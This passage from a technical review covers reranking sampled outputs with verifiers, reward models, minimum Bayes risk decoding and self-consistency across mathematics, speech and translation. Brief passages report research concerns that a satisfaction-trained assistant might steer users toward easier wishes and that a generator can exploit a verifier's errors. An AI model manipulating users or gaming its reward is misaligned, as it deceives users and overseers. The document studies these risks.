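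The generator was a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on written solutions, and it sampled 96 solutions to each problem. To choose an answer, the system added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single most probable solution | 41.1% | not measured |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
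| Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process-supervised reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome-supervised model and the majority vote together removed 64% of the wrong answers, but the vote alone accounts for most of this improvement. Cobbe and colleagues compared their verifier with a single answer, so a vote alone might also have achieved part of their 30-fold gain.

Labels for individual steps hardly helped in this experiment. The difference in faulty reasoning is much smaller than the disagreement between the people who checked it, and the two models aren't independent, because the process-supervised model's training started from the outcome-supervised one. Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised model's predictions agreed more often with the human labels for steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model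 can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps are more likely to lead to good results than they are in mathematics.

Neither kind of verifier can fully compensate for a generator that has learned to produce faulty reasoning. When a generator guided by five worked examples was trained only to reach right answers, 19.8% of its right answers had faulty reasoning. The outcome-supervised reward model reduced this to 12.4%, still above the 11.4% that the other generator achieved without a reward model.

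Comparable scores also let a system decline to answer. When the process-supervised system skipped the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Their best system, which also used a reward model to train the generator, solved 87.3% of the problems. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80%.

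Uesato and colleagues also had a safety reason for scoring steps. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy, because this raises its later ratings. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no reward for an action's effect on later ratings. GSM8K is too simple to test this argument, since a model that solves arithmetic problems has no users to influence.

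In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. They gathered 800,000 labels for individual steps in about 75,000 solutions. With 1,860 samples per problem, a process-supervised model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The harder problems and the much larger set of labels probably both contributed to the advantage. The researchers also looked for wrong solutions that the current model scored highly and had those labeled. Like the new candidates in *Generate & Rank*, these solutions exposed the scorer to mistakes it couldn't yet detect.

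A process-supervised model scores each step of a solution, and the system has to combine these scores into one. One method is to multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. This favours short solutions, just as adding up log probabilities does in translation. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step one 0.67.

Human labels are expensive, so later developers looked for automatic ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how a system called Math-Shepherd takes a partial solution, samples several continuations and counts how many reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the last step of the partial solution gets a label of 0.75. The label estimates the probability of reaching the right answer from that point, the same q that the token-by-token verifier of 2021 learned to predict. More samples make the estimate less noisy, but it still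 depends on outcomes, so a wrong step can get a high label if the generator often recovers from it, and a correct step can get a low one if the rest of the problem is too hard for the generator.

### Several rounds of training

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) combined verifier training with fine-tuning a generator on its own correct answers. In each of three rounds, the generator samples 16 solutions to every training problem. The correct ones are added to the generator's training data, and all 16 are added to the verifier's. Each new generator makes mistakes that are harder to detect, and the verifier learns from them. The method also works for short programs, which count as correct if they pass a set of tests.

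They trained the verifier on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, with a method called direct preference optimisation. It uses the same pairwise loss as a reward model, but the score r of a solution y to a problem x comes from the probabilities of two language models:

r(x, y) = β × log(V(y | x) / G(y | x))

V is the verifier, G is the fine-tuned model from which its training started, and β is a constant. When the system chooses a solution, it ranks the candidates by V alone. Rearranging the formula gives

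log V(y | x) = log G(y | x) + r(x, y) / β

This is a log-linear score, with a weight of 1 on the original model's log probability and 1/β on what the verifier has learned from mistakes. Unlike the 2021 verifier, this one includes a generator's probability in its score. It also uses the language model in its older role, scoring finished text by its probability.

Hosseini and colleagues devised a less noisy way to measure a verifier. Instead of repeatedly drawing k samples, they draw a larger set of N once, sort it by verifier score, and compute how often the top-scoring member of a random subset of size k is correct:

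best-of-k = (sum of C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × α_i) / C(N, k)

Here α_i is 1 if the solution in position i is correct and 0 otherwise, positions start at zero, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose there are four solutions and only the middle two are correct. The verifier chooses wrongly in the three of six possible pairs that include the top solution, so best-of-2 accuracy is 50%. Coverage with two samples is 83%, because five of the six pairs contain a correct solution. The difference arises because the verifier ranks an incorrect solution first.

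With 64 candidates, V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate on mathematics than earlier methods of self-training and verification, and 4 to 12 points more accurate on programming. Most of the benefit came from the first 16 candidates. On GSM8K, a verifier trained in the style of Cobbe and colleagues gained little from candidates beyond the first four. But Hosseini and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in each model, so this comparison may be weak evidence about the original method, which kept improving up to 400 candidates.

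### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A conventional verifier outputs a score directly, without first writing out any calculations. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) proposes a model that answers in words instead. The model is given a problem and a solution, and the score is the probability that it next writes "Yes" to indicate that the solution is correct. Because this is ordinary text generation, the model can write out a check before answering. Developers can also use more computation on difficult cases, for example by sampling several checks and averaging the scores.

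Such a verifier needs written checks to train on. *Generative Verifiers* used checks written by a language model. Some contained errors, but the verifier still learned from them to find subtle mistakes, and it outperformed verifiers that only output a number.

Other researchers combined the same idea with older losses. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes a reward model by Ankner and colleagues that writes out its reasoning and then assigns a score, using a pairwise loss to learn the scoring. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, which does something similar for each step and so identifies where a solution goes wrong.

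### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers trained on one kind of problem don't necessarily work on others. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests by Zheng and colleagues in which existing process-supervised models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models did better when simply instructed to check each step. This weakens the case for training a special verifier, at least where a strong general model is available. *BioPRM* (2026) concludes more modestly from these tests that developers should compare new verifiers with general models.

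Most of this research still concerns mathematics and other formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* applies verifiers to systems that look up documents before they answer, so a step also needs support from those documents. Other projects cover science and medicine, and *BioPRM* checks the steps of laboratory procedures in biology. Agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, and often nobody can tell whether an action was right until the task is over. In those cases, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers have to estimate an action's value from the outcome.

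Developers also use verifier scores as rewards for training a generator, which optimizes against the scores much more strongly than choosing from a list does. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator can learn to exploit a verifier's systematic errors without reasoning any better, whether or not the verifier writes out its reasoning. Where possible, developers avoid the problem by replacing the learned verifier with a program that checks the answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* extends such checks to individual steps, and mentions other work that uses formal verification tools to label steps for a learned verifier.

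During training, a program can check a final answer against the known correct one. A user's new question usually has no reference answer, so a system that has sampled 100 solutions must choose among them with a learned verifier or by comparing them with one another.

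## Choosing the candidate that agrees most with the others

Comparing the candidates with one another requires no second model or extra training. Speech and translation researchers call this minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. It returns the candidate with the lowest expected error, measured against the system's other likely outputs. The majority vote that Uesato and colleagues compared with their reward models is one version of this method.

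### Expected loss

A system has to return one output y′ for an input x without knowing the right output y. The loss L(y, y′) is the cost of returning y′ when y is right, for example the number of wrong words. The system's model gives each possible y a probability, so the expected loss of y′, or its Bayes risk, is

R(y′) = sum of P(y | x) × L(y, y′) over all outputs y

MBR decoding returns the y′ with the lowest R(y′), which depends on the choice of loss. If L is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else, then

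R(y′) = 1 − P(y′ | x)

and the lowest risk belongs to the most probable output, the one that the noisy-channel formula selects. That formula is therefore the best rule for someone who thinks one wrong word is as bad as a completely wrong transcript. Word error rate gives partial credit, so a different rule can do better on it.

The four candidates for "Set chart switch resolution to high" show the difference. Och and Ney's formula converts their invented recogniser scores from the tuning example into probabilities of about 0.34, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.18. The middle columns of the table give the number of wrong words in each candidate if the sentence with the ending shown were correct.

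| Candidate | Probability | "charts which … five" | "chart switch … five" | "… high" | "… on" | Expected word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set charts which resolution to five | 0.34 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Set chart switch resolution to five | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Set chart switch resolution to high | 0.23 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Set chart switch resolution to on | 0.18 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

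For the second candidate, the sum is 0.34 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.23 × 1 + 0.18 × 1 = 1.09. This is the lowest of the four, so MBR decoding returns "Set chart switch resolution to five", which has one wrong word. The most probable candidate has three wrong words. A vote that counted only exact matches would choose that candidate, because the three sentences with "chart switch" end in different words and so split their total probability of 0.66. MBR decoding still gets the last word wrong because "five" has a total probability of 0.59 and the method adds no new information about the switch.

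The first candidate would win only if its probability were above one half. A candidate with a probability above one half always wins if the loss behaves like a distance, as a count of word errors does. Returning a rival instead would raise the loss by the distance between the two if the candidate is right, and lower it by at most that distance if the candidate is wrong. Since the candidate is more likely to be right than wrong, the switch would raise the expected loss. This may be partly why rules based on word errors often lead to the same decisions as the ordinary rule, as Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney observe in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*.

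No program can add up the loss over all possible outputs. One solution is to use only the outputs on an N-best list and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1. Another is to draw N random samples y₁, …, y_N from the model and take a plain average:

R(y′) ≈ (1/N) × sum of L(y_i, y′) over the N samples

The formula doesn't need the probabilities because more probable outputs appear more often among the samples. In the example, 100 samples would contain about 34 copies of the first sentence, 25 of the second, and so on, so the second sentence's average would again be about 1.09. Many researchers use a gain G, such as the BLEU score between two candidates, and return the candidate with the highest average gain. The number of comparisons grows with the square of N, so 100 samples need about 10,000.

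### Word errors and consensus networks

In *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) used the list version to improve recognition on two collections of spontaneous speech. They argued that the ordinary rule does the most harm where error rates are high. This makes sense because a recogniser that makes many errors rarely gives one sentence more than half the probability.

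MBR decoding needs better-calibrated scores than ordinary reranking. Multiplying every log score by 15 changes the candidates' probabilities but not their ranking. In the broadcast-news example, the correct sentence had a total of −7497.28 and the version with "not really" had −7505.33, with the language score multiplied by 15. Taken literally, these totals make the correct sentence about 3,000 times as probable as the other, so the other candidates would have almost no influence on the expected loss. Dividing the acoustic score by 15 instead of multiplying the language score gives the same ranking, but the ratio is only 1.7.

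In *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (2000), Mangu, Brill and Stolcke found that this second way of scaling worked best. They took this as support for a common explanation of the language-model weight, which is that an acoustic model is far too confident because it treats successive frames of a recording as independent evidence even though neighbouring frames are very similar.

Their main contribution was to extend the method from lists to lattices. A list of fixed length covers less of the total probability as sentences get longer, whereas a lattice covers a roughly constant share. Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, had already searched lattices for the sentence with the lowest expected loss. This is difficult because a program must align two sentences before it can count the word errors between them, and one extra word can shift the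 whole alignment, so it can't add up the errors link by link.

Mangu and colleagues avoided this by aligning all the paths in the lattice at once:

1. Compute the probability of each link, which is the total probability of all paths that use it, and delete links below 0.001.
2. Merge links that carry the same word at overlapping times.
3. Merge groups of different words that compete for the same place, starting with probable words that sound alike, until all the groups form a single sequence of slots.
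4. In each slot, choose the word with the highest total probability, or no word if the paths that skip the slot have more.

They called the sequence of slots a confusion network and the resulting sentence the consensus hypothesis. For the four candidates in the table, the second slot contains "chart" with probability 0.66 and "charts" with 0.34, the third contains "switch" with 0.66 and "which" with 0.34, and the last contains "five" with 0.59, "high" with 0.23 and "on" with 0.18. The consensus hypothesis is "Set chart switch resolution to five", with 0.34 + 0.34 + 0.41 = 1.09 expected errors, as before.

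The deletions in the first step improve the alignment. Without them, a single improbable path with "be" before "me" would force the two words into different slots, even if they are alternatives for the same sound. The alignment is approximate, but it changed the number of errors between two sentences by just 0.15 on average.

The program chooses each slot separately, so it can produce a sentence that was not on any list. In one of their examples, the most probable of ten candidates is "I do inside", with a probability of 0.16. The candidate with the highest expected number of correct words is "by doing fine". The speaker said "I'm doing fine", so the first has three errors and the second has one.

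The table gives results for 2,427 utterances from telephone conversations.

| Method | Word error rate | Sentences with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable sentence | 38.5% | 65.3% |
| MBR on lists of up to 300 | 37.9% | 65.6% |
| Consensus network | 37.3% | 65.8% |

More sentences contained an error, even though the word error rate fell. The theory predicts this, because the most probable sentence is the one most likely to be entirely correct. When Mangu and colleagues used the lattice's word probabilities but allowed only sentences from the list, the word error rate was 37.6%, so about half of the lattice's advantage over the list came from better probabilities and half from the wider choice of sentences.

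On broadcast news, where utterances are about twice as long, the list version barely helped, lowering the error rate from 33.1% to 33.0%, while the consensus network lowered it to 32.5%. All these gains are small compared with what was possible. The best path in the telephone lattices had an error rate of 9.5%, so the consensus network closed only about 4% of the gap. But it required no new model, and a system could apply it after any other improvement.

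### BLEU and translation lattices

The loss can be any measure that compares two outputs. According to Mangu and colleagues, Goel and Byrne showed in 2000 that a loss based on the accuracy of name tags improved the tagging of names in recognised speech. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied the method to translation, using several loss functions. Some compared only the words of two translations, while others also used their word alignments with the source sentence or their grammatical structure. In Chinese-to-English tests, they could tune the system to a particular measure by choosing the loss.

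The first translation systems to use MBR decoding reranked N-best lists. Tromble, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, extended it to lattices, where BLEU causes a problem much like that of word errors. A BLEU score isn't a sum of contributions from separate links either. They approximated a small change in its logarithm by a weighted sum. If E is the right translation and E′ the one returned, the gain is

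G(E, E′) = θ₀ × length of E′ + sum of θ_w × (occurrences of w in E′)

where the sum covers every sequence w of one to four words that also occurs in E. Averaging over all possible E gives

expected gain = θ₀ × length of E′ + sum of θ_w × (occurrences of w in E′) × P(w)

where the sum now covers all the short sequences in the lattice, and P(w) is the total probability of the translations that contain w. The program no longer has to compare pairs of translations. It computes P(w) for each short sequence in the lattice, attaches the corresponding reward to every place where the sequence occurs, and searches for the path with the highest total.

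With their settings for Arabic, and up to a common factor, each word subtracts 1 from a candidate's score. Each single word also adds 0.29 × P(w), each pair 0.41 × P(w), each triple 0.57 × P(w) and each run of four 0.79 × P(w). A word in the middle of a sentence completes one sequence of each length, so if all four sequences have the same probability, the word raises the score when that probability is above about 0.49.

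Tromble and colleagues compared three methods on the 2008 test sets of an annual US government evaluation. The system already had weights from minimum error rate training. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Method | Arabic to English | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable translation | 43.7 | 27.9 | 41.4 |
| MBR on lists of 1,000 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 42.0 |
| MBR on lattices | 44.9 | 28.5 | 42.6 |

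For Chinese-to-English translation, the difference between lists and lattices was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Part of the improvement may come from matching BLEU more closely, since any biases in the measure the method uses also affect which candidate it chooses.

They also separated two uses of the candidates, following earlier work by Goel. The hypothesis space contains the translations the system may return, and the evidence space contains the translations it compares them against. A system can therefore choose from a short list of good translations while estimating the expected loss from a whole lattice.

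### Samples in place of lists

Neural translation systems made the lattice methods hard to use, because two different beginnings of a sentence can't share a continuation in these systems without an approximation. Most developers used beam search and returned its most probable output.

In 2020 Eikema and Aziz argued against this practice in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (MAP decoding means choosing the most probable output.) Neural models sometimes give their highest probability to a useless output, such as an empty sentence. Suppose a mostly good model gives the empty sentence a 2% probability and divides the other 98% among thousands of reasonable translations, none of which gets more than 1%. The most probable output is then the empty sentence. But about 98 of 100 random samples will be reasonable translations, with many words in common. MBR decoding will return one of these, because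 the empty sentence shares no words with any of them.

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites Eikema and Aziz's observation that random samples reflect a model's training data much better than beam search does. A beam list contains only outputs the model scores near the top, many of them nearly identical, and each appears once regardless of its probability, so the list is a poor sample of the model's distribution. An average over random samples, by contrast, approaches the true expected loss under the model as N grows.

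Sampling appeared earlier in speech recognition. The patent application *Minimum Bayesian Risk Methods for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Allauzen, Amarilli and Mohri, 2014) describes a recogniser that draws its evidence transcriptions at random from a search graph.

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag et al., 2022) replaced BLEU with neural metrics, which are networks that score a translation against a reference. A neural metric can give a high score to two translations that mean the same thing in different words, so each can count as support for the other. Neural metrics are slower to compute than BLEU, and the number of comparisons grows with N². Eikema and Aziz (2022) proposed a two-stage version, in which a fast metric removes most of the candidates before a slower one compares the rest.

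Bertsch and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in a system that summarises news articles. They drew 30 samples as evidence at the model's own temperature, to keep them representative, and 30 as candidates at a temperature of 0.5, since candidates only need to be good. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with a reference summary. Taking the most probable word at each step scored 44.0, beam search of width 10 scored 42.6, and MBR decoding scored 46.9 with ROUGE-1 as its gain and 46.0 with a neural metric. The 46.0 is more convincing than the 46.9 because MBR decoding was not maximising ROUGE-1 in that test.

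An earlier study used the same model and articles with a different metric, BEER, and found MBR decoding worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues got 46.3 with BEER and their own candidates. They attribute the difference to the candidates, since the earlier study reused its evidence samples as candidates and added the outputs of other search methods.

The results for translation from Romanian to English were much less impressive. MBR decoding used BLEU as the gain to maximise and scored 33.6 BLEU, compared with 33.2 for the better of two beam searches. Two other metrics hardly changed.

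They also tried to correct for length, as almost every reranker that adds up log probabilities must. Adjusting the probabilities in favour of longer outputs lowered the BLEU score to between 31.1 and 32.1. MBR decoding probably needs less correction because a translation that leaves out a clause also lacks words that the other samples contain. The adjustment may also have lowered the score by making the estimates noisier.

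### Self-consistency

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency for language models in 2022. The method samples several chains of reasoning for the same question, each ending in an answer. It then discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer.

Bertsch and colleagues showed that this is MBR decoding with a particular gain. Let ans(y) be the final answer in an output y, and let the gain be

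G(y, y′) = 1 if ans(y) = ans(y′), and 0 otherwise

If N samples serve as both candidates and evidence, the estimated gain of a candidate y′ is

(1/N) × (number of samples whose answer is ans(y′))

The gain of y′ is the share of samples with the same answer as y′. The candidate with the highest gain therefore has the most frequent answer, which is the answer self-consistency returns. A system can also remove the reasoning first and apply exact matching to the answers, with the same result.

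The share estimates the total probability of an answer under the model,

P(a | x) = sum of P(y | x) over all outputs y whose answer is a

Suppose one solution has a probability of 0.3 and ends in 40, while three differently worded solutions have 0.2 each and end in 36. The most probable solution gives 40, but the most probable answer is 36, because the probabilities of its three solutions add up to 0.6. Chow and Schwartz's 1989 algorithm similarly added up the probabilities of all the paths with the same words. Exact matching fails on the four speech candidates because it treats sentences with five words in common as unrelated. It works for mathematics because the answer is short and an answer that is only close is still wrong.

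The reduction explains why random samples worked better than beam search outputs in the original experiments by Wang and colleagues. A beam list contains each solution only once, so counting its answers does not estimate their probabilities. Stolcke and colleagues had avoided this problem by weighting each candidate on their lists by its probability.

Wang and colleagues got their best results from the sampling methods closest to drawing from the model's unaltered distribution. These used a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that completely unaltered sampling, which Wang and colleagues had not tested, might do better still, but it might not. Unaltered samples give the best estimate of the probabilities the model assigns to answers, but a lower temperature might produce more right answers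 by removing random mistakes. Mangu and colleagues also had to adjust their recogniser's probabilities to get the best results.

Later extensions of self-consistency correspond to other choices in MBR decoding. Fu and colleagues counted only a filtered subset of the solutions, which changes the evidence and candidate sets. Jain and colleagues compared open-ended answers by the short word sequences they share, which replaces exact matching with a graded gain. Tromble and colleagues made both choices explicit for translation in 2008.

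Voting alone removed nearly half of the wrong answers in Uesato and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K. It works when wrong answers are more scattered than right ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of its samples, and each of five wrong answers in 14%. The model is usually wrong, but with 100 samples the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong answer about 14, so the vote is nearly always correct. But if a single wrong answer turns up in 40% of the samples, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. The right answer is almost certain to be among the 100 samples in both cases, and a good verifier could still pick it out in the second, because it doesn't depend on how many samples support an answer.

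### Programs and reward models

Exact text matching works poorly for computer programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. In 2022 Shi and colleagues proposed MBR-Exec, which runs the sampled programs on some inputs and compares their outputs. For example, a program that sorts a list with a built-in function has little text in common with one that uses a loop, but both return the same sorted lists, so MBR-Exec counts them as agreeing. The method needs inputs for the programs but not the correct outputs.

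A system with a reward model can combine its scores with the vote. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, describe the usual method as MBR decoding in which each sample's support counts in proportion to its reward R:

support for answer a = sum of R(y_i) over the samples whose answer is a

Uesato and colleagues chose their answers this way. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues derive a different weight from reinforcement learning. They look for a distribution q that has a high average reward but stays close to the generator's distribution P, with a constant β that sets the penalty for moving away. The solution is

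q(y | x) = P(y | x) × exp(R(y, x) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, this is a log-linear score with a weight of 1 on the generator and 1/β on the reward model, like the one for the V-STaR verifier. MBR decoding then uses q in place of P. The samples come from P, so each one counts in proportion to exp(R/β).

Suppose four of five solutions end in 12, with rewards of 0.5 each, and one ends in 18, with a reward of 0.9. A plain vote returns 12, and best-of-N, which picks the solution with the highest reward, returns 18. The new rule compares 4 × exp(0.5/β) with exp(0.9/β), so it returns 12 if β is above about 0.29 and 18 if β is lower. As β grows, the weights become nearly equal and the rule approaches a plain vote. As β shrinks, the system relies more on the reward model, and near zero only the highest reward counts, as in best-of-N.

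Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics and short programs. They report that it beat or nearly matched the better of best-of-N and ordinary MBR decoding, even when one was much worse than the other. This is useful because developers often don't know in advance whether their generator or their reward model is more reliable.

The system can also use these weights to decide when to stop sampling. It draws samples until the sum of exp((R − highest R) / β) over them reaches a chosen target. It stops early when most samples score almost as high as the best one, and draws more when one solution is far ahead, because the others then add little to the sum. In the example, with β = 0.2, the sum over the five samples is only 1.54.

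### The method returns to speech recognition

By 2025 translation researchers had used sampled MBR decoding for several years, while speech recognisers still relied on beam search. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jinnai, 2025) tested sampled MBR decoding on four Whisper models, using the first 1,000 recordings from the clean part of LibriSpeech. The revised paper, *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2026), used all 2,620 recordings and added two other models.

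The system sampled up to 64 transcripts for each recording, excluding tokens with a probability below 1%, and returned the one with the highest average BLEU score against the others. Jinnai avoided using word error rate to choose the transcript because MBR decoding tends to inflate scores on the measure it optimises. The table shows word error rates from the revised paper, using the best of three beam widths (1, 5 and 20) for each model.

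| Model | Beam search | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Whisper medium | 5.9% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| S2T small | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| SeamlessM4T large v2 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

MBR decoding beat beam search with only four samples on the four Whisper models. On the other two models, it needed 64 samples to match beam search or do very slightly better. The large gains therefore seem to depend on something particular to Whisper.

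According to Jinnai, Whisper gives the same results with every beam width because it is extremely confident in a single output. The 2025 figures were the same at every width, but in the revised ones the small model's error rate rises from 6.7% at width 1 to 8.5% at width 20, and the medium model's falls from 8.7% to 5.9%. A very confident model would also produce nearly identical samples, which would leave MBR decoding little to improve. At width 1 the medium model does worse than the small one, so much of the error may come from a few runaway transcripts, whose long repetitions can each add many insertions. MBR decoding would reject such a transcript because it resembles none of the other samples. If this is right, the method corrects a weakness in Whisper's search more than it improves ordinary transcripts.

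Sampling also works only if the model's samples differ. Jinnai tried Wav2Vec 2.0, which predicts each short stretch of sound separately, and its samples all matched its most probable output unless the temperature was high enough to ruin them.

The improvements extended to noisy speech and other languages. With background noise as loud as the speech, the error rate of Whisper large-v3 on LibriSpeech fell from 8.1% to 5.7%. On recordings without added noise, it fell in all seven other languages tested, for example from 18.0% to 14.2% in Hindi and from 36.6% to 35.4% in Thai. In speech translation between English and Japanese, MBR decoding did better than beam search on every metric, including those it had not used as its gain function.

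Jinnai also compared the method with two recent rerankers on the same 64 samples, using the first 1,000 recordings of each test set. NoRefER is a language model trained to rank transcripts without using the audio, and ProGRes combines the recogniser's score with that of a large language model. The Japanese recordings came from ReazonSpeech, had noise added, and were scored by character error rate.

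| Method | LibriSpeech | ReazonSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 1 | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| NoRefER | 7.3% | 36.8% |
| ProGRes | 4.3% | 35.8% |
| MBR | 3.3% | 29.1% |
| Oracle | 1.3% | 14.9% |

MBR decoding closed 31% of the gap between beam search and the oracle in English and 9% in Japanese, while both rerankers made the transcripts worse. But the rerankers were at a disadvantage. NoRefER had learned to compare the outputs of models of different sizes, not samples from one model. ProGRes had worked best with GPT-4, which no longer provides the probabilities ProGRes needs, so Jinnai used Llama 3. A reranker trained on Whisper's own samples would have been a fairer test.

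The method failed on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. With added noise, its word error rate was 56.8%, compared with 38.0% for beam search. The trouble came from utterances of five words or fewer, many of them just "yeah" or "hmm". BLEU gives "yes" no credit against "yeah", and it also counts runs of two to four words, which a one-word utterance doesn't have. The candidates therefore get almost the same score, and the choice between them is close to random. A count of word errors would probably have worked better here, because among one-word candidates it picks the most common one.

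## What happens when the score is wrong

MBR decoding failed on the AMI meeting recordings because BLEU is a poor measure of one-word utterances. Every method of choosing a candidate depends on some score, and every score has errors. Choosing the candidate with the highest score makes those errors matter more, because that score is often too high.

### The selection effect

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0. A candidate can then come first through high quality, a large positive error or some of each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a candidate with score s:

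expected quality = s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If both variances are 1, the expected error is s / 2, half of the winner's score. The table shows the expected values for lists of different lengths.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best quality on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

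As the N-best list grows, the score increasingly overstates the quality of the top-ranked candidate, but that quality keeps rising. This kind of noise reduces the benefit of a longer list without making the choice worse.

A longer list does harm if a few bad candidates get extremely high scores. Suppose 30% of samples are right, and the scorer ranks right answers above wrong ones with one exception. One sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that it scores above everything else. The system succeeds if none of its N samples is of that kind and at least one is right:

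accuracy = 0.999^N − 0.699^N

Accuracy is 30% with one sample and 98% with 16, but it falls to 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. Testing the scorer on single answers would hardly detect the flaw, because it affects so few of them, but a long list is much more likely to include an affected answer. The GSM8K verifier that got worse beyond 400 samples probably had milder flaws of this kind.

### Wider beams and empty translations

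In neural translation, the faulty score can be the generator's own probability. With older statistical systems, a wider beam usually found more probable translations, and these were usually better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that almost all of them got worse beyond a certain beam width, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), which named the problem, notes that it doesn't seem to affect pre-neural systems.

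The bias towards short outputs can favour even an empty one. If a model gives each word of a good 30-word translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8^30, or about 0.12%. If the same model gives a probability of 0.2% to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. A beam search of width 10 will usually discard the empty translation, since at least ten first words are likely to have probabilities above 0.2%. With a width of 1,000, it stays in the beam and can be chosen. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports this outcome for a Russian-to-English system. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the system's BLEU score by over 20 points, and 37.3% of its translations were empty.

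Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, eliminated search errors by finding the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Their program explored one partial translation at a time and abandoned any that was already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. This could not discard the most probable translation, because adding words can only lower the probability.

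| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Brown and colleagues had warned in 1990 that a better search may find a wrong sentence with an even higher score. Here the highest-scoring translation was empty for more than half of the source sentences, and for almost all of those over 40 tokens. A stronger model from a translation competition still gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8% of the sentences.

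Nearly all the loss in quality came from translations that were too short. On about half the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne required the exact search to return translations at least as long as those from beam search, and both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. Without this requirement, the exact search scored 27.2 on the same sentences. Dividing each translation's log probability by its length raised this to 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search. Adding a reward for each word, much like Och and Ney's word count, also works well. In the Russian system, a tuned reward recovered 22 points at a beam width of 1,000, although a narrower beam with the same reward still scored slightly higher.

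### Metrics with blind spots

MBR decoding avoids empty translations, but it inherits the flaws of the metric it uses to compare candidates. Minimum error rate training has the same weakness. In Och's 2003 experiments, weights tuned to one metric usually did best on that metric and less well on others.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for flaws in COMET, a neural metric trained to predict people's ratings of translations. For about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between German and English, they drew 100 translations of each and chose one by MBR decoding. One German sentence says that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET as the metric gave the year as 1980.

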